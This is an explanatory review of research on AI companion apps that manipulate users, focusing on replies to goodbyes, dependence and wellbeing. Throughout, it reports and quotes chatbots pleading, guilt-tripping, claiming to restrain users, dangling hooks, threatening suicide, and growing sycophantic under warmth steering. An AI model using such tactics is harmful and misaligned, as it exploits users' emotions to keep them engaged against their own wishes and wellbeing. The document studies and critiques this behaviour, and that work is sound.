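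Carroll and colleagues look to the training process. They describe manipulation along four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Researchers can draw the training set-up as a diagram of causes, and an incentive exists where a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the user. For a chatbot that a company trains to prolong conversations, one such path is:

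plea → user feels guilty → user sends more messages → higher reward

An incentive alone proves little, because the system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues add a notion of intent that makes no claim about consciousness. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One test they discuss is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts.

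Suppose a company retrains its chatbot on data in which pleas no longer lengthen conversations. If the pleas disappear, the chatbot had probably learned them because they kept users talking. If they persist, it probably learned them from fiction. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure this kind of intent or how much of it makes an appeal manipulative. Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition without intent would include harmful replies that a system produced by accident while trying things out.

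*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation without reference to intent. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also considers who gains, focusing on assistants that subvert users' deliberation in ways that could reasonably be expected to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. One example is a fitness assistant that keeps people engaged by withholding the risks of too much exercise. The crisis companion does not meet this condition, because the user is the one who benefits.

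Definitions based only on outcomes have a different weakness, which is that they miss manipulation that fails. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the process of manipulation is always harmful because the manipulator fails to respect the person's ability to decide, but the outcome is harmful only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes. If a user laughs off the plea, a regulator who looked only at outcomes would find no harm and would have to let the company keep sending it until it hurt someone.

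### Persuasion, deception, dark patterns and addictive design

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any attempt to change what someone believes or does, which includes manipulation. Rational persuasion differs from manipulation because it offers reasons that a person can examine and reject. Either can involve emotion. A companion that says "you told me you'd feel awful if you overslept, so go to bed" appeals to a feeling but also gives a real reason.

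Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut et al. and Carroll et al. both treat it as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate with the truth. Someone who wants to stop you boarding a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. A companion could remind a lonely user, accurately, that nobody else has messaged them today.

A dark pattern is a design that steers users towards choices that serve the firm against the users' own aims. One example is a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel, which needn't involve emotion or deception. De Freitas and colleagues call emotionally manipulative replies to goodbyes a conversational dark pattern. The term fits well if a company wrote the replies or kept them because they keep users from leaving, but less well if the model learned them from fiction, since people generally design dark patterns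 themselves.

Addictive design works through habit and reward over many sessions. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot get someone addicted in a single step. A plea, by contrast, can manipulate someone in one message. A companion could also be very hard to stop using without ever sending a reply that looks manipulative.

### How the accounts judge the five cases

Applied to the five cases, the accounts give these verdicts on whether the companion's behaviour is manipulative:

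| Account | Farewell | Hook | Plea | Crisis | Jealous persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worse reasoning | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty mental states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Careless influence | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
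| Harm to the user | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the outcome | No | Depends on the outcome |

The "worse reasoning" account probably comes closest to ordinary judgement, because it classes only the hook and the plea as manipulative. It is also one of the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning about a late-night conversation.

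Under two accounts of manipulation, the crisis companion is manipulative because it conceals the call for help, which leaves the user with a false picture of the conversation. That doesn't make its action wrong. Many philosophers think that manipulation always counts against an action but that stronger considerations can outweigh it, and saving a life is among the strongest. On this view, it would still be better for the companion to say that help is coming and that it will stay with the user until help arrives, if that worked equally well.

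A user who asks an AI companion to play a jealous character may have consented to some emotional pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama, or using misdirection in a game, may not be wrong. The user is still pressured when the character sulks, just as someone who asks a friend to nag them into exercising still gets nagged. But the user asked for jealousy within a story, and that request no longer covers the character's behavior if the character starts to keep them from work or from their actual friends.

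Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how it has changed them. For a companion, the answers would help show whether a persona was still giving the user what they wanted. But the company has an obvious conflict of interest in asking, and the change itself may lead people to approve of it.

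### What transcripts can show

The pressure account would be the easiest for a regulator to apply using only transcripts, because a reader can see whether the user clearly said goodbye and whether the reply contains pleading, accusations or threats. When two members of De Freitas's team sorted 1,200 replies to goodbyes, their agreement was at least 0.91 on every app, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply such categories consistently, although these two had also drawn up the categories. But the team's definition also requires the reply to be an attempt to override the user's wish to leave by exploiting emotional vulnerability. An attempt implies a purpose, which a transcript cannot establish.

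Transcripts give partial evidence of trickery. When a companion promises news, the next few messages will usually show whether it had anything to say. If many transcripts show a companion making these promises mainly when people say goodbye, and rarely in the middle of a chat, the promises are probably tied to leaving, though only company records could show why.

Applying the careless-influence account requires those records from the start, because it depends on what the company rewarded and whether it checked how its methods worked. Any account based on optimisation requires them too. Carroll and colleagues note that companies seldom let outsiders study their recommender systems, partly because the findings could damage their reputations. A regulator would probably have to compel companion companies to hand over their records.

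A regulator needs evidence about users to judge harm. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In two versions of the task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, either with instructions to use manipulative tactics or with only a hidden goal. A control group read one-sided information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative cues and measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. More frequent cues did not consistently lead to more influence. The experiments tested short conversations, not relationships, but the result suggests that the number of pleas may be a poor measure of harm.

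A regulator doesn't have to settle the philosophical debate about manipulation before writing a rule. Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, naming the specific feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem is often more useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation. A rule against pleading with someone who has clearly said goodbye, with an exception for immediate danger, could be enforced using only a transcript. It would not cover the hook, which puts no visible pressure on anyone.

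## Experiments on companions that respond to goodbyes

A user who types "goodnight" has said they want to stop, so researchers don't have to guess the user's intent when they check whether a companion lets the user leave. De Freitas and colleagues studied these goodbyes in a 2025 paper. They measured how often people say goodbye, recorded how six apps reply, and ran three experiments on the effects of those replies.

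In three sets of conversations between people and chatbots, the share in which users said goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. The paper's closing discussion gives the figure as "nearly a quarter", which fits only the highest of the three. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so a company that responds to them mostly reaches its more engaged users. Most conversations end without a goodbye, and a study of goodbyes can't show how an app treats people who simply close it.

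### The audit of six apps

The team tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They included Flourish as a contrast because they expected it to let people leave. Flourish is a wellness app that sold no premium extras at the time. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

The "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract came from conversations between the actual apps and simulated users. OpenAI's GPT-4o made small talk with the companion for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They repeated this in 200 separate conversations for each app. On Replika they used a new account every time, and on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they picked popular characters at random.

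Two authors sorted the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's. With 200 replies per app, the margin of error is up to about seven percentage points either way, so chance could explain the difference between PolyBuzz and Talkie, but not the gap between those two and Chai.

The headline figure of 37.4% (374 manipulative replies out of 1,000) excludes Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2% (374 out of 1,200). The abstract reports 37.4% alongside the total of 1,200, and the closing discussion overstates it as "nearly half". Neither percentage measures what a typical user encounters, because every app counts equally regardless of how many people use it.

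Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, which is surprising because its developer had published a method for rewarding replies that kept users typing. The company may have changed its methods between 2023 and 2025. Still, anyone who had predicted the rates from how openly each app's maker pursued engagement would probably have expected Chai's to be among the highest.

The researchers drew up six categories after reading the replies:

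| Tactic | What the reply does | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 79 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer questions | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something to gain by staying | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back or forbids them to go | 50 |
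| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 12 |

These counts, worked out from the paper's percentages, add up to 401 because some replies used more than one tactic.

Premature exit is the most common tactic and also the mildest, since friends often say "leaving already?" to each other. The test may have encouraged it. The researchers told GPT-4o, which played the user, to keep the conversation flowing with comments and follow-up questions, so the user seemed interested and then left abruptly after four exchanges, which might have surprised a human too. But even excluding every reply with this label, 246 of the five apps' 1,000 replies, about a quarter, used one of the other tactics.

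The two coders agreed closely, but their paper had predicted that Flourish would produce no manipulative replies. The comparison would have been stronger with outside coders who didn't know which app had produced each reply. De Freitas and colleagues conclude from Flourish that a company's design aims affect how its app behaves, which is plausible, but a single wellness app can't establish it. The audit gives firmer support to the narrower conclusion that these apps can produce manipulative replies within minutes of a user's first message, before any relationship has formed.

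### Testing the replies on people

To test whether such replies keep people talking, the researchers recruited 1,161 adults online. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then announced that the required time was over and asked the participant to send one of three farewell messages. Jessie answered with a randomly assigned line, either a neutral goodbye or one of five replies from the audit. The team did not test ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then click a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid 17 cents for each extra minute but did not say so beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

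The table gives the average amount of further conversation in each group.

| Jessie's reply | Messages | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("Goodbye and take care") | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
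| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five manipulative lines prolonged the conversation by every measure. Fear of missing out, the "hook" of the previous section, had by far the largest effect. The paper's figure of "up to 14x" for engagement is the increase over the neutral group, so people who got the hook sent almost 16 times as many messages as that group.

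That ratio is so large because almost nobody writes back after a polite goodbye. The hook added an average of a little over three messages and 82 seconds. It also had a built-in advantage over a plain goodbye, because anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to stay, and usually had to write back. Responses also varied widely around the averages. In the restraint group, the standard deviation for time was twice the mean, so a few people probably stayed for several minutes while most left quickly.

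### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reply's effect these feelings explained. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative lines, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. The researchers found no role for guilt or enjoyment.

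The evidence about feelings is weaker than the comparison between the six lines. The researchers assigned the lines at random but could not assign the feelings, which people rated only after the conversation ended. Someone who had stayed to chat may have decided afterwards that they must have been curious.

However, the participants' messages support much of the analysis. Two of the authors read 250 conversations, 50 for each manipulative line, all from participants who had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of the conversations, the person said again that they were leaving. The authors also classed 42.8% as polite, 30.5% as driven by curiosity and 14.8% as negative, and a conversation could fall into more than one category.

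Everyone in the hook sample showed curiosity, often with a reply like "Sure what is it?". The restraint line provoked the most hostility, with 32.6% of replies hostile, including "Are you threatening me?". But 43.5% of the people who answered that line were polite, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening. More than half of those who answered the plea, "I need you!", were also polite. They had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier and knew it was software, but many still tried not to hurt its feelings.

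Much of the extra "engagement" was therefore people trying to leave politely or complaining that they couldn't. But the 75.4% figure covers only people who wrote back. It excludes participants who read Jessie's reply and clicked the button without replying, as most people did after the neutral goodbye.

Another experiment tested whether the hook works only after a user has had time to build rapport with the companion. The researchers randomly assigned 1,160 American adults to chat for either 5 or 15 minutes and then to receive either the hook or a neutral goodbye. The hook again prolonged the conversation, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference. On a 100-point scale, average curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher after the hook than after the neutral goodbye, while enjoyment was about the same.

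The hook therefore works on people who barely know the chatbot. The experiment can't show whether a relationship would make manipulation more effective, because ten more minutes with Jessie is too short to stand in for months with a companion. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that tactics based on guilt or obligation might work better after longer or more intimate conversations.

### Whether the tactics cost the company anything

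A company might avoid these tactics if they drove customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 American adults imagined using an app from a fictional company called Companiona. They read a short exchange in which a user said goodbye and the companion gave one of six replies. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to warn others about it, and how much the company deserved to be sued.

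| Companion's reply | Intent to quit | Negative word of mouth | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Restraint | 74 | 67 | 37 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 17 |

The needy and coercive lines did badly on every measure. The hook, which had kept people talking longest, did no worse than the neutral goodbye on any of them. It came closest to doing worse on a separate question about the company's legal liability, where it scored 64 and the neutral line scored 58, but chance could explain the difference.

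In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), Julian De Freitas, the paper's lead author, offered the explanation that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when it exploits their fear of missing out. The experiment suggests something slightly different, since participants did rate the hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the company.

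People who notice the manipulation may still be partly protected from it. According to the abstract of a talk De Freitas gave in August 2026 (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*), curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive manipulative intent. This finding is not in the 2025 paper, so the team appears to have revised its analysis, although other researchers were still citing the 2025 preprint in September 2026.

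The finding that the hook doesn't hurt the company should be read cautiously. The researchers had changed the neutral reply to "Okay. That's all for now", which is curt enough to put some people off on its own. The hook might have looked worse compared with the warmer goodbye from the Jessie experiment. Participants also never found out whether the companion had anything to say. Real users would, and those who had repeatedly fallen for an empty promise might be less forgiving than someone who had only read about one.

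A survey of this size would also miss losses that matter commercially. A hook that drives away only one or two users in a hundred can lose a company more messages than it gains, as in the invented one-day test described earlier. About 190 people read each line and rated their intentions after a single exchange, which is far too little data to detect a loss that small. The experiment found no obvious backlash against the hook, but that doesn't establish that the hook is profitable.

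De Freitas argued in the same interview that tactics people don't register as manipulative are particularly pernicious, and that regulators may want to define which ones are acceptable. This concern makes sense because customers are unlikely to punish a company for something they don't mind. But the audit gives little sign that companies had already perfected such tactics. Only 58 of the five apps' 1,000 replies used fear of missing out, while more used emotional neglect, which was worse for the company on every measure. A company that had optimised its goodbyes would probably have chosen differently. The mixture seems more likely to have come from imitating fiction, or from training that nobody checked closely, although some of the apps may also have had users for whom pleading works better than it did on strangers.

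### Evidence from real relationships

The experiments used paid participants, with an average age in the forties, who were not in a relationship with the companion. Those who met Jessie spoke to it once. Some may have been in a hurry to finish, which would make the tactics look weaker than they are, while others may have kept chatting because they thought the researchers wanted them to. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), earlier research by De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. "I need you" may affect people in such relationships very differently. The researchers did not follow participants afterwards, so the results do not show that any of the lines caused lasting harm.

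Several 2026 studies looked at other apps or at longer relationships. None randomly assigned people to different goodbyes, so the best evidence that these tactics prolong conversations still comes from one team.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another tried to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, which replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was wary of another AI relationship.

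Guilt seems to matter much more here than it did with Jessie. One participant said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. Chen and Hiniker report that participants felt obliged to look after companions that seemed to need them. If that is typical, the plea that ranked last with strangers in the Jessie experiment could be among the most powerful in established relationships. This is a guess from a few interviews, and it is the possibility the experiments were least able to test.

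Some of the behaviour described in these interviews could also bring in money directly. A user of the app BIMOBIMO said that her companion angrily blocked her when they argued. Winning it back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users. Their interviews are better evidence of what users experienced than of why it happened. For instance, the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on someone with a mental illness in a novel. The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants chose which extracts to share, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

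### Later audits

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. On each app, they followed a script from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription, which included telling the companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. This is a much more final goodbye than logging off for the night.

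Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's sent a slightly guilt-inducing message but described its character walking away. Paradot's sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. Rauh and colleagues say these replies are consistent with the earlier audit but are single messages, not a systematic test. The replies are also hard to classify. Replika's question could count as emotional pressure to respond, but many ordinary companies also ask departing customers why they are leaving.

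This audit's larger contribution is showing how widely the apps use dark patterns outside the conversation. The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps, many of them related to payment. When a user closes a chat on HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to. Linky puts its daily rewards on the subscription page, so users who collect them keep seeing the offer. Replika shows the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens. Linky, Paradot and Replika all give the relationship a level, which rises as the user does certain things and unlocks new features.

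An audit that looked only at replies would miss an app that said goodbye graciously and then interrupted the user with a pop-up or sent a notification the next morning. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) is similarly broad in scope. It is a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, and Karpas describes its classification as covering data extraction and coercive monetisation as well as emotional manipulation.

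Broader audits, however, require more disputable judgements. When Rauh's team let its annotators record dark patterns that didn't fit an existing category, the annotators disagreed about 12% of these cases, twice the average rate. One disagreement was about a character that thanked the user after a purchase.

Researchers are also automating tests with more detailed simulated users than the ones GPT-4o played in 2025. *CompanionSafe* (2026) gives each simulated user a background and a state of mind, such as a divorced student in severe financial difficulty who hides personal problems from friends. The test covers manipulation, and in one example Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed for consistently respecting the user's wish to leave. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used simulated users to test Replika and found that its supportive,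 mirroring replies could reinforce harmful behaviour when users were at risk. This problem could remain even in an app that no longer pressured users to stay.

Some gentler replies to a goodbye fall outside the six tactics. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants left for school, his ChatGPT companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. The reply didn't delay him. *EUDAIMONIA* would count an uninvited line like this as an engagement hook because it encourages the user to return, although many parents say much the same thing when their children leave for school.

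Audits that use a new account for each conversation also can't detect changes in how a chatbot treats a user over time, even across 200 conversations. Chu and colleagues found that, over four weeks of repeated conversations, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions and became more likely to set boundaries or refer them elsewhere. The later behaviour was arguably more cautious, but a companion could just as easily become clingier.

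## Attachment, dependence and wellbeing over weeks of use

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes someone seek closeness and feel distress at separation. Children form such bonds with their parents and adults with their partners, and they usually benefit from them. People also become attached to AI companions. This attachment is different from heavy use and from dependence, and a person can have any of the three without the others, but critics often treat attachment as a sign that something has gone wrong.

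Emotional dependence is reliance that persists although it brings little benefit, or that crowds out other sources of support. It is different from attachment and from heavy use. A widower who talks to a companion for half an hour each evening might miss it badly if the company shut it down, but if he still sees his friends and enjoys the conversations, he is attached, not dependent. A novelist who tests dialogue on Character.AI for five hours a day is a heavy user but may feel no bond. A student who spends only twenty minutes a night with a companion may still depend on it if she keeps having the conversations after she has stopped enjoying them and no longer phones her sister.

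Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They use "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens people's control over their own decisions. They decided against a threshold based on intensity alone because it would require deciding how much comfort from a chatbot is too much.

### Liking and wanting

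Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can continue after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps going back to a slot machine that stopped being fun long ago. In milder cases, people spend time on something that gives them little pleasure and lose sleep, exercise or company as a result.

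Kirk and colleagues built their four-week trial around this distinction, which a short test of engagement would miss.

Fading pleasure and growing attachment don't prove that anything is wrong, since both also happen in good marriages. As Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, a good marriage differs from dependence because it continues to benefit the people in it. A trial therefore has to track people's wellbeing as well as their feelings about the chatbot.

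### Setting the dose of warmth

The researchers used a steering vector to vary how much relationship-seeking behaviour the model showed, meaning the things a model does to build a bond. These include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal interest.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction:

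new activations = old activations + *λ* × *v*

Here *v* is the vector and *λ* (lambda) is the dose. To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They then trained *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it was as warm and sociable as the trial allowed.

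The researchers steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models that had only been instructed shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people perceived more warmth as steering increased, and very little loss of coherence.

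Raising the vector's dose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89%. Some of the effects attributed to "warmth" may therefore come from flattery.

### Four weeks of conversations

In spring 2025, 2,028 UK adults joined the main trial, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a dose, a conversation topic (their own emotional life or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions about a month later.

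The table compares people who used a warm model (either positive dose) with people who used a cold one (either negative dose). Most outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (consistent with chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
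| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Relying on it for problems or advice | +2.7 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (consistent with chance) |

In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold models more engaging, and the rest from their finding the warm ones less so. A company that compared the two only on the first day would have greatly overestimated how much its users would prefer the warm version a month later.

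Attachment, by contrast, rose. The main measure was separation distress, or how strongly participants agreed each Friday that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. It rose by about two points a week across the trial, and slightly faster with warm models, even though people felt less understood as the weeks went on. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. Some sadness at an ending is ordinary, so this measure is a fairly weak stand-in for wanting.

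To test behaviour as well, the researchers announced at the end of the trial that the servers would shut down, and let people either leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 66 points, compared with 36 among those who left. But the overall difference in goodbye rates between people with warm models and people with cold ones could have been due to chance.

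Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues suggest that strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience may put people off when they come from something that isn't human.

Commercial models appear to have moved towards that peak. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1, to score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and that the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. GPT-4.1 judged single replies rather than long conversations, and the data end before the release of the models people use today.

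The warm models lifted people's mood slightly straight after a conversation, by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this effect shrank over the month. The lift did not carry over into emotional health, which combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or social health, which covered loneliness and social connectedness. The trial was large enough that the margin of error rules out an average difference in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is very small.

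After a month, people who had discussed their emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who had debated policy. The researchers compared both groups with people who had only one conversation, to find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm. The policy group had better emotional health than the single-conversation group, while those who discussed their emotional lives had about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

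That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomise people between the month-long trial and the single conversation. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from those who sign up for a single conversation. The trial gives strong evidence about how warm models compare with cold ones, but much weaker evidence about whether a month of talking to any chatbot changes people.

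Memory had little effect, even though companion apps feature it prominently. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but had no detectable effect on their enjoyment or health. Participants also found warm models more personalised than cold ones, even when neither had memory. The memory consisted of summaries of a few weeks of short chats, so the result may not apply to a companion with years of information about someone's life.

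### Wanting more and liking less

Some people may respond badly even when the average doesn't show it, so the researchers fitted one trend to each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and another to their wanting (separation distress). They then sorted people by whether each trend rose or fell.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
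| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues say that the 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less showed signals of dependency formation. The figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who debated policy with a cold model, so it is not a rate of dependence among companion users. Participants were classified by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and the jump in sadness in the final week probably pushed many of the wanting trends upwards. The profile also does not show that anyone had lost sleep, neglected friends or tried to stop and failed.

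The comparison between groups is more useful. The researchers expressed it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

There was one additional person with the profile for every 23 people who used a warm model rather than a cold one. The figure was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It was 11 for a warm model and emotional topics, the combination closest to a real companion, compared with a cold model and political topics. Rates estimated from the published odds ratios were roughly 25% with warm models and 21% with cold ones. They were roughly 27% for warm models with emotional topics and 18% for cold models with political topics.

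Most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm, emotional chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold, political one too. If the profile is an early stage of dependence, an increase of nine percentage points would still matter for a product with millions of users, but nobody has yet followed these people long enough to find out whether it is. The trial also limited them to about ten minutes a day with a chatbot they hadn't chosen, so it provides little evidence about someone who talks for hours to a character they designed.

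### Heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined much heavier use in two linked studies published in 2025. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, dependence and affection. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

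Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey probably missed many of the people it was meant to study, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

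In the other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They varied whether participants used ChatGPT by text or voice and what participants were asked to use it for. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

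The finding about heavier users came from a randomised trial, but the trial didn't assign how long people used the chatbot, so the finding is no stronger as evidence of cause than the same result from a survey. Kirk and colleagues did find that a chatbot's behaviour affected attachment, perhaps because they had twice as many participants and a more precise way of changing that behaviour. Neither trial found that the chatbot's behaviour affected loneliness.

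### Why lonely people and heavy users overlap

Heavy use might make people lonely, loneliness might lead people to use companions heavily, or something else, such as a divorce, might cause both. A companion could help every user while its users remained lonelier than everybody else. Suppose 100 people start with a loneliness score of 70 and take up a companion that lowers it to 65, while another 100 people stay at 30 and never try one. In a survey, the companion users would then score 35 points higher for loneliness.

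Comparisons based on users' own words have the same problem. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Any of these could make someone's posts more distressed, and a comparison group corrects for that only if its members were going through something similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions, but having few ties could explain both the low wellbeing and the search for support.

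Following people over time lets researchers see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, which suggests that isolation and social chatbot use reinforce each other.

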